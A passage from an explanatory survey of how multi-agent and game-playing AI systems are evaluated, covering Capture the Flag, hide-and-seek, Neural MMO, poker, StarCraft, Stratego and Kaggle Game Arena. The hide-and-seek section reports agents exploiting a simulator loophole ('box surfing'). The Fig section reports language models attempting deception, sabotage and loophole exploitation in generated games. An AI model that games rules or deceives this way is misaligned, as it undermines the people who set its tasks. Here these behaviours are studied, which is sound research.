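| Without planned sequences of commands | 13% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Without control of units in groups | 7% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The number of enemies destroyed largely follows the win rate, while unit quality hardly changes. The researchers conclude that the removed parts help the agent use its army well, not build better units. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between finished agents, because the versions differ only in what the researchers removed. The version in the last row loses three parts, because planned sequences and replanning don't work without group control. However, destroying enemies is so closely tied to winning that it explains little about how the agent wins. The drop in vision without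 images is more informative. The samples are also small, and the top two rows differ by only three wins (13 against 10).

The shares are still useful when models almost never win. In free-for-all games and in matches against a larger team, most language models had win rates at or near zero. The shares showed that every model's army strength had dropped to about 0.3, so the models were failing to keep their armies alive.

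### Who chooses the events

Every count depends on someone's judgement of what is worth counting. *DSGBench* (2025), which tests language models in strategy games, bases its StarCraft II metrics on expert views of what matters. One metric, the technology completion rate, divides the number of technologies a player has researched by the number of relevant ones. A player who wins with an early attack before researching much would get a low score. Another metric divides resources spent by resources collected, so spending on useless buildings raises the score as much as spending on useful ones.

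A longer list of metrics reduces this problem but does not remove it. Even with 11,192 metrics per game, Hawili and colleagues had to go through the replays tick by tick to compare the expert's timing with the agents'. They knew to look for coordinated attacks because experienced players use them. An effective tactic that no player had ever used would be much easier to miss, which is one reason other researchers cluster recorded behaviour without choosing the events first.

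## Finding strategies nobody defined in advance

Some researchers look for strategies that no predefined metric covers by recording agents' behaviour or network activity, then searching for patterns.

### Capture the Flag

In an early example from DeepMind, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). Each team has a flag at its base. Players score by carrying the other team's flag back to their base while their team's own flag is there. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

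The agents received only the screen image and their game points. A program generated the maps at random, so agents could not rely on memorising a layout. Thirty agents trained together as a population. For each game, the system picked one agent at random, added three others with similar Elo ratings, and randomly split the four into teams of two. Each agent had its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag. From time to time, weaker agents copied the networks and reward tables of stronger ones, with small random changes. Training lasted about 450,000 games.

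The researchers rated each team by adding up its members' Elo ratings. This assumes that a player contributes the same amount whoever its teammate is, so the ratings can't show that two particular agents play well together.

### Forty people and two professional testers

The researchers then ran a tournament with 40 people who had experience of such games. Each person played two games against scripted bots, then seven in randomly mixed teams of people and agents. They could not talk to one another, and nobody told them which players were agents. Pairs of people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then their estimated chance of winning was 5%.

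The agents reacted faster and aimed better than people. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and took about 0.26 seconds to try to tag an opponent who came into view, compared with 0.56 seconds for people. When the researchers made the agents miss as often as people, the agents still beat a scripted bot team more often than people did, though their average lead in flags was about the same as people's.

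Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Capture the Flag with a built-in delay of 0.267 seconds. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

Two professional game testers looked for weaknesses more systematically. They played as a team against a fixed pair of the original agents on one complicated map. After six hours, they could win consistently. They had mapped the agents' preferred routes and planned their captures to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time and drew 6.3%. Those percentages fit four wins and one draw in 16 games. If they did play 16 games, the true win rate could be between about 10% and 50%.

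### Reading game facts from the network

To find out what the agents had learned about the game, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments, from slightly in the past to slightly in the future. This gave 200 questions, and they could get the true answers from the game engine. For each question, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the answer from the agent's memory, the numbers its network carries from one moment to the next. The regression uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is yes.

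The researchers scored these estimates by how often a moment when the fact was true got a higher estimate than a moment when it was false. Guessing scores 50% and perfect estimates score 100%. For the fact that both flags were lying away from their bases, the trained agent scored 91%, and an agent trained by self-play with fixed rewards scored 70%. They also tested an untrained network with random weights, which matters because even a random network retains some information about the images it has just received.

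Facts about the agent's own base became readable first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate. Some facts could be read from a single artificial neuron. One neuron, for example, responded when the teammate held the flag. The test for such neurons required 97% accuracy, which is a weaker test for rare situations. If a teammate held the flag only 3% of the time, always answering "no" would be 97% accurate.

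A fact that can be read from an agent's memory may have no effect on what the agent does. To test whether the agent uses the fact, researchers would have to change the part of its memory that holds it and see whether the agent's actions change. Jaderberg and colleagues came closer to such a test by measuring how strongly the agent's choices, and its estimate of future reward, responded to small changes in each pixel. The estimate was sensitive to the flag, other players and on-screen information. This is evidence that the agent uses what it sees, but not that it uses any particular fact in its memory.

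### Thirty-two kinds of two-second clip

The same study grouped the agents' play into recurring behaviours without naming them first. The method has four steps:

1. Cut recorded games into clips of two seconds, or 30 moments, and describe each moment by 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether a teammate is visible.
2. Train one network to compress each clip into 128 numbers and another to rebuild the clip from them. Clips with similar play tend to get similar numbers.
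3. Sort 400,000 clips into 32 clusters according to these numbers.
4. Count how often each cluster occurs in a player's games. The researchers call the resulting list of frequencies a behavioural fingerprint.

They compared fingerprints using the Hellinger distance. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of time that two players spend in cluster i, it is:

distance = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢ × qᵢ))

The distance is 0 for identical fingerprints and 1 for players with no cluster in common. Suppose one player spends 50% of the time defending, 30% following a teammate and 20% waiting in the opponents' base, and another spends 20%, 30% and 50% on the same three activities. The distance between them is 0.26.

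The clusters included tactics that people use, such as defending the home base and "camping" in the opponents' base until the flag reappears. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then almost disappeared. Defence became more common towards the end, when the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag had doubled in the agents' reward tables.

Only agents with the full network design, which has one part that updates quickly and another that updates slowly, learned to camp. In a separate test without opponents, pairs of these agents captured 37 flags per game, while pairs without the slow part captured 23. The researchers attribute the difference to a coordination strategy that the simpler agents lacked. This supports the idea that the clusters reflect real differences in play.

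People's fingerprints were closest to those of agents that had trained for 200,000 games. The agents' Elo rating had passed that of the best fifth of participants at around 180,000 games, so the agents were most like people when they were about as strong as the best participants. But the human data came from far fewer games, since each person played only nine. A fingerprint also depends on the opponents, because a player who is often tagged spends more time waiting to return.

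The method still depends on which features people choose. The 56 features record what kind of room a player is in and whether it is near a flag, but not which route it takes. The professional testers beat the agents by learning their preferred routes, a weakness that clusters based on these features could not have revealed.

DeepMind later extended the training method to the full game of Quake III Arena, and the population-based approach also became part of AlphaStar.

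### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), researchers at OpenAI found strategies mainly by watching the agents play. The game is hide-and-seek, with one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Seekers can't move for the first 40% of the game. Then, at every moment, hiders earn +1 each if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers earn the opposite. Agents get no reward for using the objects.

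The agents went through six stages during self-play:

| Stage | New strategy | Approximate games of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from the start |
| 2 | Hiders build a fort from boxes and lock it | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use a ramp to jump into the fort | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the fort | 380 million |
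| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building the fort | later |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Surfing works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and holds it can move itself and the box.

Baker and colleagues explain why reward and Elo ratings don't reveal changes in strategy. A flat reward curve may mean that neither side is learning or that both sides are improving equally. Reward can also move in the wrong direction for a while. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Elo can show that agents beat their earlier versions, but not whether they found a new strategy or improved an old one.

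The researchers also tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. Changes in these numbers matched several stages of strategy, and locking before the seekers could move rose sharply when the hiders learned to build forts. But the total distance a box moved doesn't show where it went. In a variant where seekers collected food, the hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in, although the researchers had expected a large fort around the food. Either strategy would have made the boxes move more, so total distance alone couldn't distinguish them.

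Videos of the best moments can also mislead. Box surfing is striking to watch, but box movement in the main part of the game rose only slightly when agents began doing it. A few clips prove that a behaviour is possible, but measuring how often it happens requires counting it over many randomly chosen games.

The six stages also depended on the training conditions. Only four appeared when there were no walls, and only two when each team also had just one agent. The list therefore describes what these agents learned in this setting, and other strategies may be possible in the same game.

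### Five transfer tests

Because watching agents becomes impractical as games grow more complex, Baker and colleagues proposed using separate tasks to measure what agents have learned. They took agents trained in hide-and-seek, reset the last layer of their networks, and trained them further on five tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with agents that started from random weights and agents first trained with rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

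| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box, then return to the starting place | slightly better than both others |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | slightly better than both others |
| Place boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both others |
| Remember how many of six boxes went behind each side of a wall | slightly worse than the exploring agents |
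| Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as starting from random weights, but slightly slower |

The shelter result is surprising because hiders spend much of their training building shelters. Baker and colleagues think that the agents' skills are too entangled with the rest of their behaviour to reuse easily, and that the better results came from reusing the agents' ways of processing what they see. If so, an agent can have a skill and still score poorly on a transfer test.

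The researchers repeated the tests with agents from each of the six stages. Agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first at locking a box and returning, but performance on the construction tasks had no clear link to the stage.

In the box-counting task, unlike the others, the agent's network stays fixed and a new classifier reads the answer from its memory. Agents from the first stage did far better than later ones, although they had not yet learned to build with boxes or lock them. This is another reason not to treat a classifier's success as evidence that the agent is skilled at using the information.

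### Learning codes from recordings

OpenAI published some of its hide-and-seek agents with labels for their stages, which let other researchers check whether a program could find the same strategies by itself. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) does this with a program called MOHBA. It uses only recordings of what each agent did and the state of the game at each moment, without the rewards, the agents' networks or any information about how they trained.

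MOHBA learns a short list of numbers, or code, for each recorded game as a whole, and another for each agent in it:

1. One network reads the recording and produces the joint code, which describes how the agents behave together.
2. A second network reads the same recording and produces an individual code for each agent.
3. A third network tries to predict each individual code from the joint code.
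4. A fourth network tries to predict each agent's actions from the state of the game and that agent's individual code.

The networks train together to maximise:

log-probability of the recorded actions − β × (D₁ + D₂)

D₁ measures how far the individual codes are from the third network's predictions, which links the two levels. D₂ measures how far the joint codes are from a mixture of eight bell-shaped clusters that the program learns at the same time. The constant β sets the weight of these two penalties.

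An example shows why the codes come to represent behaviour. Three agents start at the same point in every game, and each can earn reward by climbing any of three hills. The starting point can't be used to predict which hill an agent will choose, so predicting the agent's actions requires a code that includes this choice. Each code has only four or eight numbers, too few to store every action, so it has to summarise them.

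In this game, two training runs earned similar total rewards but produced different behaviour. The codes showed that one agent behaved the same way in both runs and that the other two chose different hills. In another game, two agents each had two possible targets, A and B, and earned nothing if both chose B. Of the four possible combinations, MOHBA found joint clusters for only the three that earned a reward. It also showed that one training run kept switching between two joint behaviours because one agent kept changing its target.

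For hide-and-seek, Omidshafiei and colleagues took four saved versions of the agents, which OpenAI had labelled as running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They recorded 100 two-against-two games with each version and pooled the recordings. MOHBA's clusters matched these labels well, both for the whole game and for individual agents, although it was not given them. The seekers from the running-and-chasing version stood out most. Fort building was slightly closer to ramp defence than ramp use was, although ramp use came between them in training. They suggest this is because seekers struggle to reach the hiders in both fort building and ramp defence.

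The match is visible in a plot, but the researchers gave no score for it. The test is also fairly easy because each label applies to a saved version of the agents, not to a single game. MOHBA could therefore separate the versions by any consistent difference, such as how fast the agents move. The test covers four known stages, so it doesn't show whether MOHBA would find a strategy that the researchers had missed.

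### How many clusters, and who names them

The number of clusters is a choice, and the usual measures don't settle it. Omidshafiei and colleagues measured the average distance between each recorded game and the average of its cluster, where lower is better:

| Game | 4 clusters | 8 clusters | 16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents and three hills | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Two agents and two targets | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

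More clusters almost always reduce this distance, so choosing the lowest value would favour ever smaller groups. Where the curve flattens is more informative. The game with two targets has three successful joint behaviours, so four clusters are nearly enough. The game with three hills allows 27 combinations of choices, so even 16 clusters have to merge some of them. In more complex games, nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance.

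In the same comparison, a simpler version with a joint code but no individual codes formed clusters about as compact as MOHBA's, but its error in predicting actions in the hill game was 6.9, compared with 1.3 for MOHBA. The main clusters remained when the code length and β were changed, but in a more complicated task, longer codes produced more clusters and a larger β made them overlap more.

A person also has to name each cluster by watching examples and deciding what they have in common. The name "camping" implies that the agent is waiting for a flag, but the clips were grouped only because their features are similar. Comparing names that several people chose separately would show how much each name depends on the viewer.

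In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) divide recorded play into skills and build a hierarchy from simple skills to more complex ones, without labels for the actions or rewards. They tested the method on images from Minecraft and Craftax, a similar game, but not on competitive multiplayer games.

### Fig: starting from the behaviour

In *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, October 2026), by contrast, the user names a behaviour, such as betrayal, and the program builds games designed to bring it out. The players are language models.

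Fig first uses a language model to split the behaviour into narrower ones and write criteria for recognising it. It then selects suitable games from a catalogue of 135 text games or invents new ones. It can change a game's rules, its opponents or the instructions to the tested model. A coding agent then builds each version. Before accepting a version, Fig runs two scripted players, one that shows the behaviour and one that avoids it, and rejects the version if both produce the same actions or outcomes.

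Fig scores a behaviour on attempt, execution and success. An attempt is any step towards the behaviour, even a failed one. Execution means the model carries out the defining action, and success means the action has its intended effect. If an automatic check of the game record is positive, that result is final. Otherwise, a language model reads the game and gives the verdict.

An auction game shows why it is useful to score attempts and executions separately. Each player has 100 coins to bid on three items. In the original game, the program rejects bids of 70, 70 and 0 because they add up to more than 100. Fig's version checks each bid separately, so a player can spend more than it has. Models tried to overspend in 2 of 15 original games and 13 of 15 altered ones. The program blocked them in the 2 original games, but they succeeded in all 13 altered ones.

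Five models each played 204 scenarios three times, with instructions to play to win. For 60 scenarios, the researchers could also compare the altered game with its original. "Exploitation" here means using a loophole in the game.

| Behaviour | Attempt rate in all scenarios | Change from original game, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 80% | +15 (−3 to +35) |
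| Deception | 55% | +6 (−5 to +18) |
| Betrayal | 50% | +9 (−15 to +32) |
| Sabotage | 43% | +16 (+2 to +32) |
| Exploitation | 30% | +20 (+1 to +44) |
| Covert coordination | 13% | 0 (−4 to +4) |

Only sabotage and exploitation increased by clearly more than chance would explain. A high attempt rate alone is weak evidence that Fig's changes had an effect. In one coalition game, models cooperated in 14 of 15 original games and in all 15 altered ones. The rates also depend on the instructions. When the researchers told models to explore the game's mechanics as well as win, the average attempt rate rose from 47% to 57% in the scenarios they could compare.

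Execution and success rates show differences between behaviours that attempt rates do not. Models rarely tried to exploit loopholes, but they usually succeeded when they did. Rates of deception, which Fig defines as keeping up a false belief over several turns, fell sharply from attempt to execution and again from execution to success. Part of the drop for cooperation came from the scoring. In the game Avalon, the judge found 15 executions but only two successes, sometimes because it took a "mutually beneficial" outcome to mean winning the game.

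In a sample from the catalogue games, the judging model and a person agreed in 49 of 57 cases on whether an attempt had occurred. Two people agreed about as often, in 17 of 20 cases. People agree on a behaviour more easily when they have a written definition, and the clusters from Capture the Flag had none.

Fig's task is therefore easier to check than finding unknown strategies, but it can't replace that search. A category as broad as exploitation would cover box surfing, but the loopholes Fig tests are known in advance because Fig creates them, whereas nobody at OpenAI had planned for agents to surf on boxes. Fig's attempt rates also come from games built to encourage a behaviour, so they don't show how often models would behave that way in ordinary play.

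Misunderstandings can also produce behaviour that looks strategic. In a generated game called Lantern Berths, one model repeatedly mistook the number of players in a location for its score. When another player entered the same location, the model wrongly concluded that an ally had betrayed it, and it based its later attempts to recruit partners on that mistake.

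## Open competitions and games against people

In most of the tests so far, the researchers chose the opponents. Open competitions and matches against people bring in outside players who want to win and can look for tactics that work against one particular agent, as the two professional testers did against DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents. The developers also lose some control over the test, because they can't decide who takes part and the opponents may improve from one game to the next.

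### Merging servers in Neural MMO

Neural MMO is a simulated world modelled on massively multiplayer online games, in which many players share one map. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version. Agents search the map for food and water and can attack one another. Food tiles run out and grow back slowly, so agents compete for them. Each agent earns a reward of 1 for every time step it stays alive.

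Average lifetime is a poor measure of skill in such a world because it depends on how many other agents compete for the same food and how good they are. The researchers borrowed a solution from commercial online games, whose operators sometimes merge two servers into one world. They trained agents in four settings, with at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents alive at once, then put the agents from two settings into the same world and compared their lifetimes. The agents from the larger setting did better every time, and changing the number of agents in the test did not alter this.

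The larger settings also had more policies, one for every 16 agents, so the tournaments can't separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more varied ones. In other runs on a single map, Suarez and colleagues varied the two separately. The population explored more of the map when there were more agents, and the groups settled in different regions, or niches, when there were more policies. A single policy tended to follow one long path into the map, while eight policies produced many shorter paths. The researchers think each group moves away from the others to find an area with enough food for itself. Their evidence is maps of where the agents went, without a measure of how far the groups separated.

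OpenAI reported that a single desktop processor was enough to train an effective policy. This made the game suitable for public contests.

### The 2022 contest

*Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that received 1,679 submissions. Sixteen teams of eight agents shared each map. A team earned 4, 10 or 21 points for each of four tasks (exploring, gathering, finding equipment and defeating other players), depending on the hardest level that any member completed, so the maximum was 84. The team with the most points after 1,024 steps won.

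Entrants could test their agents at any time against 15 built-in teams, in three stages of increasing difficulty, and the organisers ran weekly games among the entrants. Forty-eight teams passed the first stage, and six were clearly better than the strongest built-in team. Some entries that had ranked high in the first two stages fell behind when they played other entrants, which Chen and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the built-in opponents.

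Each entry played about 1,000 final games against randomly chosen opponents. Because the opponents varied from game to game, the organisers ranked entries with TrueSkill instead of average score. An average can also hide differences in consistency. If half the opponents are weak, an entry that scores 70 points against weak opponents and 10 against strong ones has the same average as an entry that scores 40 against both, but the second is more dependable.

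### How TrueSkill works

Microsoft researchers published TrueSkill in 2006 as a way to rate players in online video games. It describes each player by two numbers, an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. In each game, a player's performance is its true skill plus random variation with standard deviation β, and the player with the higher performance wins. The predicted probability that i beats j is

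P(i beats j) = Φ(t), where t = (μᵢ − μⱼ)/c and c = √(2β² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If i wins, and draws are impossible, the estimates change as follows:

new μᵢ = μᵢ + (σᵢ²/c) × v

new μⱼ = μⱼ − (σⱼ²/c) × v

Here v is the height of the normal curve at t divided by Φ(t). It is 0.8 when the two players have equal ratings and grows as the result becomes more surprising. Both uncertainties shrink after the game.

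New players usually start with μ = 25 and σ = 8.3, and β is 4.2. When two new players meet, the winner's μ rises to 29.2 and the loser's falls to 20.8. If a new player instead beats an established player with μ = 25 and σ = 1, the new player gains 5.4 points and the established player loses less than 0.1. Under Elo with a fixed step size, both would move by the same amount.

TrueSkill can also rate a game with sixteen teams directly. It treats the finishing order as 15 comparisons between neighbours (first beat second, second beat third, and so on) and fits the ratings to all of them at once. Elo would need to treat the game as 120 separate pairwise games. Like Elo, TrueSkill can't represent cycles or show which team attacked which.

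### Scripted and learned entries

Chen and colleagues sorted the entries into hand-written programs and learned policies, and tracked the best score of each kind during the contest. Hand-written programs led at first, but learned policies later overtook them, and did so sooner in the stages with harder opponents. They conclude that hand-written rules are quick to get working but improve less against complex opponents.

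The comparison also depends on who worked on each kind of entry. The best score jumped after the organisers released a starter kit, an example learning program and a replay viewer, so part of the improvement probably came from better tools. The five best entries included both hand-written and learned agents.

Similar scores could come from very different play. Four entries each averaged close to 69 points, but one earned many of its points by defeating other players while another did best at gathering and finding equipment.

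The organisers released 20 of the submitted policies, including cautious and aggressive ones of both kinds. Other researchers can test agents against these outside policies without running a new contest. But anyone can now train against them, so they are held-out players only for researchers who keep them out of training.

### The 2023 contest

*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025, covers a contest in which each agent received its own task at the start of a game, such as reaching a place or obtaining an item. The score was the share of 63 test tasks that the agents completed, and very few of these tasks had appeared in exactly the same form in the standard training set. Entrants could train for only about eight hours on one graphics processor.

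The organisers tested the policies in two stages. First, each policy controlled all 128 agents in a game. Then the nine best policies played together in each game, controlling 14 agents each. The table shows the top five policies and the organisers' baseline.

| Entry | Tasks completed among its own copies | Tasks completed among nine policies |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 17.1% | 25.2% |
| Yao Feng | 16.6% | 24.9% |
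| Saidinesh | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| Mori | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.1% | 10.1% |
| Baseline | 6.0% | 6.4% |

The entries rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. A strong policy does worse among its own copies because they are strong rivals. The best entry completed 2.9 times as many tasks as the baseline when each played only among its own copies, and 3.9 times as many in shared games. After extra games failed to separate the top two, the organisers declared a tie.

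The organisers also read the code of the top five entries and retrained each from scratch. Four kept their ranks and matched or exceeded their original training performance. Mori, which had placed fourth, did not quite do so, and the organisers attributed this to its sensitivity to the seed. Its author had pointed out that searching for a lucky seed can raise a score without improving the method. A contest ranks submitted agents, so it is weaker evidence about training methods than a comparison over many seeds.

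### Six-player poker

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) presented Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It computed a basic strategy by self-play, without using human games, and improved it by searching ahead during play.

Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong human players rather than to find an equilibrium. In a six-player game, if players each choose a different equilibrium, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium, as in the three-player game of heads and tails.

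Carnegie Mellon University described two tests of Pluribus. In one, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the other, two professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus.

Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, called milli big blinds. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* reports that Pluribus won 48 per hand against five people, which it calls a very high win rate, and 32 when five copies faced one person. The big blind in these games was $100, so 48 is $4.80 per hand, consistent with the figure of about $5 from Facebook AI, whose researchers helped build the program. Ten thousand hands is a small sample because one large pot can outweigh hours of play, so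 the researchers adjusted the results with AIVAT, which removes part of the effect of luck without favouring either side.

A program that wins money against five people plays better than the table as a whole, but it may win most of it from the weakest player. When one person plays five copies of the program, there is no weaker human to win money from, so the result shows more directly whether a single expert can profit from the program's habits. The person is also the only outsider at the table, but this is probably a smaller handicap than it was for lone agents in Diplomacy, because poker players have less need to cooperate.

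Pluribus did not adapt to the professionals, who could adjust to it. Brown told Discover that it won even when people had time to observe its strategy and adapt.

### Anonymous games on a public ladder

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind entered its program AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under an anonymous account. The service chose the maps and opponents, and AlphaStar received no information about who its opponents were. DeepMind also imposed delays and limited the program's actions per minute so that it would not win through speed alone.

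The final version played 30 games with each of the game's three races, starting from the rating an earlier version had reached after 60 games. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. A version trained only to imitate human games ranked above 84%. Because the ladder matches players of similar rating, the rating is more informative than the win rate, but 30 games per race give only a rough estimate.

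Anonymity kept conditions fairly stable, since opponents could not prepare for AlphaStar or recognise it if they met again. It also prevented them from looking for a weakness over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. DeepMind (2019) published the replays, so people could study AlphaStar's play afterwards.

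During training, a league of agents searched for weaknesses. Three main agents, one per race, trained against themselves and past members of the league, playing extra games against those that beat them most often. Three "main exploiters" trained only against the current main agents. Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The exploiters regularly started again from the version that imitated people. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 saved players.

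In smaller experiments with one map and one race, main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Training methods with similar Elo ratings could differ in how much their agents forgot. Plain self-play reached 1,519, almost the same as the mixed method used for the main agents, but its worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixed method.

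### Three days of open play

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. In April 2019, shortly after it beat the reigning world champions, OpenAI let anyone play against it for a few days. By OpenAI's count, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and the program won 99.4% of them.

The 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams won more than once, and a few found ways to win that they could repeat. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, three wins in a row would happen about once in five million attempts. The overall win rate therefore doesn't describe games against the teams that had found a weakness. Most teams had little time to look for one, since the average team played only two or three games. OpenAI would have learned more about the program's weaknesses from 1,000 games against the most successful teams than from another 7,000 against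 newcomers.

### Stratego, where one opponent can be enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, a long match against one very strong player is a clear test of an agent's strength. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports such a match for Ataraxos, a program that plays the board game Stratego. Each side secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways and sees an opposing piece's type only in battle.

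The opponent was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The 20 games took place over three weeks, which left Niemeijer time to rest and prepare. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to human play. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, for a score of 85%, counting draws as half.

If the players were equally strong, the chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would be 17/65,536, or about 0.03%. Sokota and colleagues point out that this calculation treats the games as independent, even though Niemeijer could change strategy between them. But that flexibility favoured Niemeijer, so it is unlikely to explain the program's lead. In a separate event, visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

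The match is strong evidence that Ataraxos plays better than the best people, but weaker evidence that it has no serious weakness, since one person had only 20 games to find one. KataGo was also far stronger than any human player when an exploiter found a way to beat it almost every time.

| Test | Human opponents | Games | Result for the program | Could people study it between games? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
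| Pluribus, one copy | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 hands | +48 milli big blinds per hand | Yes |
| Pluribus, five copies | Two professionals, separately | 5,000 hands each | +32 milli big blinds per hand | Yes |
| AlphaStar | Players the ladder chose | 30 per race (final version) | Above 99.8% of rated players | No, its account was anonymous |
| OpenAI Five | Any team that wanted to play | 7,257 | Won 99.4% | Yes, if they came back |
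| Ataraxos | One world champion | 20 | Scored 85% | Yes, for three weeks |

### Who plays, and who comes back

The results in the table are not on a common scale, and researchers can't fix this by rerunning the tests. Niemeijer's first match against Ataraxos can't be repeated, because he has now played it. Ladder players improve, retire or change their habits, and game companies change maps and rules. If a program scored 90% against a world champion next year, it might be better than Ataraxos, or its opponent might have been less well prepared.

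Contests between programs are easier to repeat because organisers can save the entries, but their conditions also change. During the 2023 Neural MMO contest, the organisers lost 90% of the computing and technical support they had been promised. They effectively dropped one track and rewrote the evaluation while the contest was running.

Entrants also decide for themselves whether to take part. Of the 540 people who signed up for the 2022 Neural MMO contest, 111 submitted an entry, which Chen and colleagues found was the highest share among a dozen similar contests. The people who stay are probably more skilled or more interested than those who leave. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a typical programmer would do, or of which method would win if equally skilled people worked on each. The planned MARL-BattleGrounds tournaments will have the same limitation if entrants choose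 their own methods.

How far people have adapted to a program affects the results. They may lose their first games because its style is strange to them, and after many games they may win with one trick that works only against that program. An average over all the games mixes the two situations. Reporting results in order of play, separately for new and returning opponents, would show whether people were learning to win.

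### Kaggle Game Arena

Game Arena, a platform for games between language models, avoids some of these problems because a fixed version of a model doesn't learn between games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests, run it. By November 2026, 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had played 147,015 episodes. An episode is one complete match, or 100 hands in poker. The ten games include chess, checkers, poker, bargaining and a word game for teams.

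Playing every pair of models equally often would have taken 384,200 episodes. Many of these would have added little, because the better model was already clear after a few games. A program called the scheduler therefore gives more games to close pairs. About every four minutes, it does the following for each game:

1. It fits Elo-style ratings to the results so far.
2. For each pair, it divides the difference between the two ratings by its standard error, and converts the answer into a confidence q that the higher-rated model really is better.
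3. If q is 0.95 or less, it keeps the full target T, which is 20 episodes in each playing order for most games.
4. If q is higher, it reduces the target to T × (1 − x³), rounded down, where x = (q − 0.95)/0.05.
5. It requests new episodes only for pairs that are still below their targets.

If the difference is two standard errors, q is 0.977 and the target falls from 20 to 16. At three standard errors, q is 0.9987 and the target is 1. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other played 96% of the maximum number of episodes, and pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%. The scheduler reduced the evaluation's cost from an estimated $3.8 million to $1.4 million.

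Plomecka and colleagues checked the method on an earlier chess tournament in which every pair of 18 models had played 40 games. The scheduler used 1,462 of the 6,120 games on average and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly over all pairs. It also found the same top five as the full tournament every time, while the even spread did so 55% of the time. But the scheduler's ratings were no closer to those from the full tournament than the even spread's were.

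Each match in the two team games had two copies of a model on each side, and the scheduler mistakenly counted it as four separate results. It therefore stopped some comparisons too early, and the savings in those games are overstated. The final ratings count each match once.

### One number for ten games

The overall leaderboard fits a single rating per model to all ten games and gives each game the same total weight, so that games with many episodes don't dominate. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313). Of the nine games it played, Carbon came first in six, second in two, and last of the 39 models in Dots and Boxes.

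Nearly equal ratings can also conceal large differences. In the first release, which covered 23 models, Claude Opus 5 had 247.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243.3. By the Elo formula, Opus 5 should win 50.5% of their games. Their actual results against each other depended heavily on the game:

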